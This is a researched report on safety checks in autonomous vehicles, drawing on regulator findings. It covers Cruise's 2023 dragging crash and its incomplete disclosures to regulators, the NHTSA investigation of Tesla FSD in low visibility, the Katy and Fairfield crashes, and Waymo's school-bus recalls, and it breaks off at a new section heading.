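Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company designed the pullover to reduce danger and disruption after a collision. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or delay an ambulance. Cruise was also under pressure to keep its cars out of the way because they had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. After one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged designers to get cars moving again quickly.

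The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, then moved again to seek a better stop at the roadside, which was meant to be its minimal risk condition. A minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop, and the car had already made one. Pulling over makes sense after a sensor fails on a clear road, but after a collision someone may be beside the car or under it.

The best check at this stage would have been a rule that kept the car stationary after any collision until a person confirmed that nobody was in danger. Cruise already had the staff and equipment for this. Its remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had been moving for around three seconds.

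Such a rule would leave more cars standing in traffic, perhaps for several minutes if the data connection is poor or the remote staff are busy. On a motorway, the danger of being hit from behind might justify an exception. But on a city street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait is unlikely to do as much harm as dragging someone. Because the rule would apply only after a collision, it would add few stalls to those San Francisco already had. Remote staff can make mistakes too, as later cases at Waymo showed, but Cruise's staff in Arizona would have had a side view of the woman's legs.

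Koopman argues that Cruise had also removed its safety drivers too early. A driver on board might have slowed down when the woman stopped in traffic, and would very probably have noticed running over her. Safety drivers can miss a great deal, as the Tempe crash showed, but here the evidence included bumps that even the remote staff reported hearing.

Cruise chose a narrower remedy, updating its collision-detection software. It reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update fixed the known error, but the same subsystem still determined whether the car moved.

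Cruise estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had called the event an extremely rare "edge case". But if each of the 950 cars with this software drove 200 miles a day (an illustrative figure), the fleet would cover 10 million miles in 53 days and 100 million in about 17 months.

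### Six hours from Arizona to the crisis team

The remote staff apparently knew what had happened almost at once. According to notes from interviews Cruise held about a week later, one operator described a pedestrian thrown onto the robotaxi's bonnet and bumps that "you could see and hear", and another said the car was already pulling over. This evidence is second-hand because Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator: one declined and the other didn't reply.

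Their knowledge did not reach the people managing the crisis. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, and a bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash. Cruise's incident team classified the event as a minor collision twenty minutes after the crash and took nearly two hours to upgrade it to a major one.

Other evidence was also slow to arrive. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. He was told to bring the phone to Cruise's premises instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The photographs and videos entered the company's database at 2:23 a.m. The car's full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest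 of the car's data.

Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies but abandoned it, according to one employee, because it required too much manual work. The online "war room" grew to more than 200 people and focused on news coverage. Early stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, but it ended before the dragging. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after impact.

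At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, director of systems integrity Matt Wood told the war room that the car had driven on after stopping, probably with the woman underneath. He had worked this out from the remote centre's data.

A short report from the remote operator to the crisis team would have saved most of that time with almost no effort. Koopman recommends a written log and a scripted handover that reports any injury first. Cruise could also have required the incident team to treat any report of a person under the car as a major emergency.

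Around midday on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked senior management whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. The engineers had spotted the danger, but they needed permission from executives who were trying to expand the service. A safety officer with the power to halt the fleet would have been a stronger check, although each unnecessary halt would cost the company money and strand its customers.

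### What the regulators heard

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's first briefings to officials that morning. In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case someone asked about it.

Cruise's approach was to play the full video and wait for questions, but Wood was sharing it over a home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two people at the NHTSA meeting recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. During the discussion, someone remarked that the last thing you'd want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Recollections differ on who said it first, but no one from Cruise mentioned that the car had done that.

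Cruise and the DMV disagree about what happened at the next briefing. The DMV stated that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it likely that Cruise had tried to play the full video and that technical problems had kept officials from seeing the end. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging.

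The video played properly that afternoon at a meeting with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had not known this either, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The DMV later wrote that it had learned of the movement from another government agency.

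Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal wrote the first report, filed on 3 October, without knowing about the car's second movement, but the deputy general counsel, who did know, approved the draft. A week later the same paralegal filed a second report with no changes and no review by a lawyer. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after its parent company, GM, acted as a partial check by pressing for a fuller account.

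The recording was more useful to regulators than anything Cruise wrote. NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of 3 October, and one of its officials later said the agency learned of the dragging by watching it. The DMV did not receive a copy until 13 October, three days after asking for one. If the car had sent its raw recording straight to every regulator, neither a bad connection nor a cautious lawyer could have hidden the dragging. Regulators could keep such recordings confidential if companies objected that they reveal trade secrets or injured people's identities.

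After Cruise's senior managers learned of the dragging, they decided not to correct the company's public statement, partly because they thought a correction would damage their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop and showing them a video that ended at the impact. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith concludes that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. He also objects to describing the event simply as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that leaves out the driver who hit her and fled.

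### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with the city, which Cruise would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

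Some evidence points the other way. One interviewee recalled that a colleague who had been at the DMV meeting said, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The firm accepted that two senior employees may have felt relieved afterwards, but reasoned that this didn't prove there had been a plan. That is fair, but knowingly leaving officials with a false impression is serious even without a plan.

The investigation also had limits. Investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Smith points out that the investigation covers almost none of GM's internal discussions, although GM was one of the law firm's clients. He also criticises the redactions in the technical report, which hide even the number of cameras on the car, and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to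 assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. However, much of the most damaging evidence against Cruise comes from those reports.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Because intent was part of the charge, the admission makes the law firm Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look generous. It doesn't directly contradict that conclusion, since the firm looked mostly at what individual employees had intended, and companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial.

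### The penalties and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure arguably did more than the crash to shut the company down. The DMV gave both as reasons in its order, saying that the omission had hindered its oversight and that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether similar cars could respond safely to pedestrians. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and in early November it recalled the software in all 950. Vogt resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce.

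The fines were small by comparison:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had offered $75,000.
- In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Cruise had amended four of them, including the two that omitted the dragging. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that the company had to report regularly on its operations and meet the agency every quarter.
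- The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024).

GM then withdrew from the robotaxi business. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation that January, records that Cruise had stopped operating and that none of its driving software remained on public roads.

NHTSA had opened that investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. The agency analysed 2,759 incident reports and counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. It noted that the car had tried to avoid each one. It closed the investigation without deciding whether the cars should have slowed down sooner.

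## When the car must notice that it cannot see

Cruise's software chose a dangerous manoeuvre because it had misjudged where the impact was. A driving system can also fail by not detecting that its sensors no longer work well. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the clearest example because it relies entirely on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can hide the road from every camera facing it.

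FSD does more than Autopilot, including turning at junctions on city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. The Tesla software that drives the car is also meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough for it to drive safely, and to warn the driver in time.

### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Tesla also developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

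According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), engineers objected to the change, warning Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them.

Tesla has published little about how the detector works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks about their training images and thresholds. This suggests that the detector learned from examples to score how badly the view is impaired, and that it acts only when the score passes a threshold.

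The car can deal with some problems by itself. Wipers clear rain, headlights help in the dark, and a camera can adjust its exposure to bright light. The detector matters when these measures are not enough.

### Why a camera is a poor judge of itself

A blocked lens is fairly easy to detect because the same dark patch stays in every picture. Fog is harder to detect because it lowers the contrast gradually, and a car hidden in it leaves a smooth pale area much like an empty road under a grey sky. The detection network's confidence scores don't help, because the network gives no score to an object it hasn't found. The Therac-25's dose meter had a similar weakness, since it read low when the beam overwhelmed it.

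A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a stopped car is in the lane ahead at 1 moment in 1,000. The camera system misses it 1 time in 1,000 on a clear day but half the time in dense fog. A radar misses it 1 time in 20 in either weather, and gives a false echo on 1 in 1,000 empty stretches of road. The calculation assumes that the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated.

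| Chance that a stopped car is ahead | Clear day | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds nothing (no radar fitted) | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Camera and radar both find nothing | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| Camera finds nothing, radar finds something | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 3 |

A camera-only system outputs "nothing ahead" in both kinds of weather, although that output is 500 times less trustworthy in the fog. Adding a radar makes a missed car much less likely. It also helps the software detect a camera problem, because if the radar keeps detecting vehicles that the camera doesn't, the camera is probably impaired.

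The last row also shows a drawback of radar. On a clear day, almost every object that only the radar detects is a false echo, perhaps from a bridge or an overhead sign, and a car that braked for each one would endanger the traffic behind it. The software needs a rule for when the sensors disagree, and the best rule depends on the visibility. Tesla had trouble with this before it dropped radar. At Delray Beach in 2019, emergency braking would activate only if the camera and radar detected the same object, which never happened.

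A camera-only system can measure how far ahead it detects things that should be there, such as lane markings, and treat a shrinking distance as a loss of visibility. This is better than waiting for something to look wrong, but the check uses the same images as the driving software, so it isn't independent in the way a radar would be.

A warning also has to come early. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react travels 58 metres before braking and another 60 metres while braking hard at 7 m/s², so the warning has to come about 118 metres, or 4 seconds, before the obstacle. If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres and the warning comes only when the obstacle appears, the driver has to be going about 40 mph or slower to stop in time. In thick fog the car therefore needs to slow down as well as warn the driver.

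### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes one of Musk's two main arguments, that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. The other is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same.

The argument about noise holds on a clear day, when a radar with poor resolution mostly adds false echoes to an accurate picture, but it is much weaker in fog or glare. Musk seems to have accepted part of this in private messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert. He conceded that vision combined with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He still expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with the available radar. Lambert replied that high-definition radars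 did exist, and Musk didn't respond to that. Lambert is a persistent critic of Tesla, but he was quoting Musk's own messages.

The comparison with human eyes supports using cameras for ordinary driving. But people also crash in fog and low sun, and a careful driver who can't see knows it and slows down. Tesla's software needs to do the same.

Tesla's strongest evidence is its crash record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between airbag crashes with FSD on. It puts the US average at about 699,000 miles, which makes FSD look more than seven times as safe. The advantage falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 times when the comparison is with Teslas driven manually with emergency braking and similar features active, which go about 2.1 million miles between such crashes.

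The second comparison is fairer, but drivers decide when to use FSD and may avoid it on difficult roads. They also take over when it makes mistakes, so the figures describe the car and driver together. The figures also can't settle the argument about radar, because they don't compare FSD with and without radar. A system could be safer than a human on average and still be dangerous for a few minutes in a dust cloud.

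In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability for its cameras that it said eliminated the effects of glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could recover detail from an overexposed scene. It would help less with thick dust, which stops much of the light from reaching the camera.

### The investigation into FSD's warnings

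NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD on hit and killed a pedestrian. The agency dates that crash to 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. By that date the agency had linked the problem to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and was examining six more incidents.

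When NHTSA opened the new phase, it wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at detecting a vehicle ahead, but nobody has published a test of whether it would have prevented these crashes.

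Tesla estimated that its updated detector, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is a weak defence, because an earlier warning might have affected a crash without preventing it, and by Tesla's own analysis the update would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but it doubted that either version gave adequate warnings.

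NHTSA thinks the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. A detector that doesn't register fog may also leave no record of it, so the failures that matter most could be the hardest for Tesla to find in its logs.

A driver using FSD can't tell how well the cameras are working. Sunglasses or a sun visor may give the driver a good view while the sun blinds a camera. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to step in. This weakens Tesla's best argument, which is that FSD requires an attentive driver, who can often see fog or glare without a warning.

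Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, camera-based driver monitoring won't activate if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Because drivers may put on sunglasses when the sun is low, low sun could weaken FSD's view of the road and its view of the driver at once, which is a common-cause failure. Tesla's driverless cars have no driver to warn.

### What the agency asked Tesla in July 2026

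NHTSA sent Tesla a request with 24 parts on 2 July 2026. Many of its questions would help any outsider trying to judge a detector of this kind:

- How long does the software take to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long after that does it alert the driver?
- Which conditions can't it recognise?
- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare?
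- How often has the detector been right and wrong, and how many of its training images show fog, glare or airborne dust?
- What has Tesla done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and did this cause more missed dangers?

Every checker faces a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It may have had good reasons, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver who has stopped watching the road is likely to miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA asked Tesla for any studies behind the decision.

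The agency also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but Tesla and NHTSA haven't made the contents public. The document could be important evidence, because Tesla would find it much harder to defend a safety gap it had measured than one it had overlooked.

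The request also asks whether 15 statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate. Tesla had posted that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions", and Musk had posted that it could operate in all conditions. Drivers who believe such claims have less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those about the radar document, the photon-counting update and the details of each crash. NHTSA had announced no recall from this inquiry by early December 2026.

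### Katy: a driver who overrode the system

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight where the road ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that the self-driving software was on, and local authorities first reported that the car's driver assistance had been engaged, so the crash looked like a failure of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software.

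Three days later, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, supported this account. The driver had turned FSD on, but the car's data showed that he then pressed the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

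The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and nobody has established why Butler pressed the pedal. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he said he had passed out after turning on FSD while changing the music. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

Tesla's account was right on the main point, and people who blamed the software did so too quickly. But for more than three weeks, the public had only the driver's word against the word of a company with a lot to lose. The NTSB's report was more credible because the board doesn't sell cars, although Tesla is a party to its investigation. Recorded data that outsiders can read exposes a manufacturer's mistakes and also protects it from false accusations.

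The finding leaves some questions about the car's design open, because the Model 3 allowed full acceleration on a short residential street with a house at the end. Teslarati reports that by September 2026 Tesla was adding Automatic Collision Evasion, which can intervene while a person is driving. It would have helped in Katy only if it could override a fully pressed accelerator. Designers have good reason to be careful about that, because a driver sometimes needs full power to escape danger.

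### Fairfield: a driver who said he was asleep

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield with flares and cones while they investigated a fatal crash. A Tesla drove into the closed area at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

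If he was right, FSD didn't stop for a closed road full of flashing lights, and the cabin camera didn't get a sleeping driver to respond in time. Flares and emergency lights at night might have impaired FSD's cameras, which would connect the crash to the problem in EA26002, but no investigator has reported that they did.

His statement is still weak evidence about the software. Someone woken by a crash may not know what the car was doing, and the Katy case shows that a driver's first account can be misleading. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) notes that the highway patrol didn't say whether the system had been engaged throughout. Digital Trends reported later in October that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on at impact, although the car's logs could show it. Earlier, in May 2021, the highway patrol said Autopilot had been engaged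 in a fatal crash near Fontana, then said a day later that this was unconfirmed (InsideEVs, *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*).

The video the highway patrol released shows the impact but can't show who or what was driving. To determine that, outsiders need the car's record of whether FSD was on, which pedals the driver pressed and what alerts the car gave. Such data made the software look less responsible in Katy, but could make it look more responsible in Fairfield.

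Public accounts of a crash sometimes leave out driver-assistance use that appears in the company's data. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* describes a Tesla filing on a May 2026 crash in Clute, Texas, in which a Model 3 hit something at 104 mph and its driver died. The filing listed driver assistance as "verified engaged", but no police statement or news report had mentioned it. This doesn't show that the software caused the crash, because companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The driver could have overridden the system, as in Katy.

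The difference is rarely clear from Tesla's public filings. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes two reports in which the company blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and the operating area as confidential business information. Tesla may have a fair claim to protect details of how its software works, but the software version would show whether a car had the updated detector. A record of the pedals and alerts in the last 30 seconds would reveal very little to a competitor.

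## Remote helpers and fleet-wide faults at Waymo, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver who could fall asleep or press the wrong pedal. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker, who gives advice but doesn't steer. The worker may act as a check on the software in the driver's absence, but the worker's advice can also cause errors. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, asked for advice, and drove past the bus because of the answer.

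By then, Waymo had been working for about three months on how its cars behaved around school buses.

### A courtesy rule and a stopped bus

Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. It had only one media report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

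Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

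In these cases the car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. A wrong prediction then triggered a courtesy rule, which overrode the reason for stopping. A separate checker with its own way of detecting the stop arm could have blocked the move by applying a fixed rule that the car must never set off while the arm is out.

The August software release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six incidents since May. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the first videos from Austin to the first week of classes in August. Any incident that happened before the car received the new software must have had another cause.

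### The cameras on Austin's buses

Every school bus in Austin carries several cameras that record drivers who pass it illegally, and the footage goes automatically to an enforcement service. The cameras gave the school district evidence that didn't depend on Waymo's sensors, logs or willingness to report. The district also had no stake in Waymo's success, but it lacked the authority to take the cars off the road.

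Waymo also detected the problem through its own monitoring. The company dates the first known case to 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October an internal safety committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. That is fairly quick for a change that engineers had to write and test, but eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last car's update. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time.

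On 5 November Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

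The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) adds that Waymo didn't answer when Reuters asked why it had declined.

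Waymo had some grounds for refusing. The demand covered more than eight hours of the day, including both rush hours, and some of the five later violations may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update. But in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman mentions two less drastic options that, as far as he knew, Waymo had not taken: putting safety drivers back in the cars, or using online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

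On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had updated the last car, another of its cars passed a bus that was loading students, so the argument about unfinished updates no longer held. Sneed said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office also emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause as the district had requested and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. Every car already had the remedy, so the recall changed nothing on the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last dated 14 November, and reported no collisions.

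A district spokesman told the Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning." Human drivers, by contrast, tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and Koopman puts the share of repeat offenders in Austin at only 2%. Ticketing one Waymo makes no difference until engineers change the shared software, which then improves every car at once.

Human drivers illegally pass school buses far more often in total. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes an Austin official who put the district's count at a little over 7,000. But there are far more human drivers, so the totals don't show who is safer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was confident that its cars do better than people around school buses. Koopman's rough estimate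 is that Waymo's cars did perhaps ten times worse. An outsider would need to know how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus to settle the matter, and NHTSA asked for that number in December 2025.

### One question and a wrong answer

The Austin incident of 12 January 2026 began differently from those that led to the recall. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video.

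At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way and a turning lane. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were strobing and both of its stop arms were out. Then:

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
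3. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it.

Six vehicles, the Waymo and five with human drivers, passed the bus without crashing. A human driver might well have done the same as the Waymo, but the Waymo had already done better than the other five by stopping first.

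The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the worker answered "No", or reported what the worker's screen showed. The prompt's wording would have made a mistake easier, though. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a worker with doubts about either could answer "No". It also omits that the car has already stopped and will drive on after a "No", and it includes nothing about children or whether the stop arms are out.

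The camera images could also have misled the worker. A strobing light is dark part of the time, so a still picture or a jerky video may catch it while it is dark. Four cars had just driven past, which would suggest to most people that the bus wasn't loading. A driver at the scene has the same distractions but also knows what happened in the previous half-minute and can keep looking. A remote worker who joins partway through sees only a small part of the scene and gets a question that someone wrote months earlier.

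Even a much better prompt would leave a problem with the design, which is clear from the four possible outcomes.

| | Worker answers "Yes" | Worker answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Bus signals are on | The car stays stopped, as it would have anyway | The car passes the bus illegally |
| Bus signals are off | The car waits for no reason | The car drives on, correctly |

If the signals are on, the best the worker can do is leave the car where it is, so involving the worker gives the children no extra protection and adds another way for the stop to go wrong.

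Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars meet 1,000 school buses with their signals on. The software wrongly drives past ten without contacting a remote worker. It stops for the other 990 and refers 100 of those cases to remote workers, who wrongly tell the car to proceed in 2% of them. The cars therefore pass 12 buses illegally. Better workers could reduce the total to ten but no further, because the software never refers those ten cases to them. Someone would have to monitor the cars without waiting for a request to catch those errors.

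Waymo has a good reason for asking, given in the table's second row. Buses park, break down and wait at depots, and a car that could never leave a stopped bus would block the street. But a wrong "No" could kill a child, which is far worse than the short delay caused by a wrong "Yes". A safer design would let one worker keep a car stopped but require more than one to release it, or would make the car wait until it had detected the arms folding in. A second worker would help less if both watched the same poor video.

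NHTSA had identified this weak point in advance. In the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked what role remote assistance played and under what criteria it could let a car pass a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs the screens its remote staff use. The Austin incident happened less than six weeks later. NHTSA was collecting information for an investigation and had no part in the cars' daily operation.

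### Did the fix work?

Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. Only four came after the letter of 20 November. The update probably helped, because the rate fell from 1.5 incidents a week in the autumn to well under one, even allowing for the winter holidays.

The remedy didn't end the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a "recall query", RQ26006, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wrote that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a small news site's account of the filing,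 notes that NHTSA kept the total number confidential.

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked, because that period was much longer. The school year was about 13 weeks old when Waymo finished the update, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. At Austin's rate of 1.5 incidents a week, the first period would contain about 20. If the update had cut the rate by 60%, the second would still contain 21. NHTSA's statement is therefore consistent with a fix that prevented over half the incidents and with one that did nothing. The hidden total would help distinguish between these cases.

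Some of the later incidents may have been unrelated to the fault Waymo repaired. The update stopped cars from moving to accommodate a bus when they should have stayed stopped for it. It would not have prevented the 12 January incident, in which the car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. Both faults look the same on a bus's camera, so a company that has found one convincing cause can easily stop looking for others.

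Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In Austin, where every bus has cameras, eight months without a citation would be good evidence of improvement, even with the summer holidays included. It would be weaker evidence in places where a violation counts only if somebody happens to film it. Waymo's first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, drew no citation. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and nobody has reported an injury in any of the school-bus incidents.

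### The child in Santa Monica

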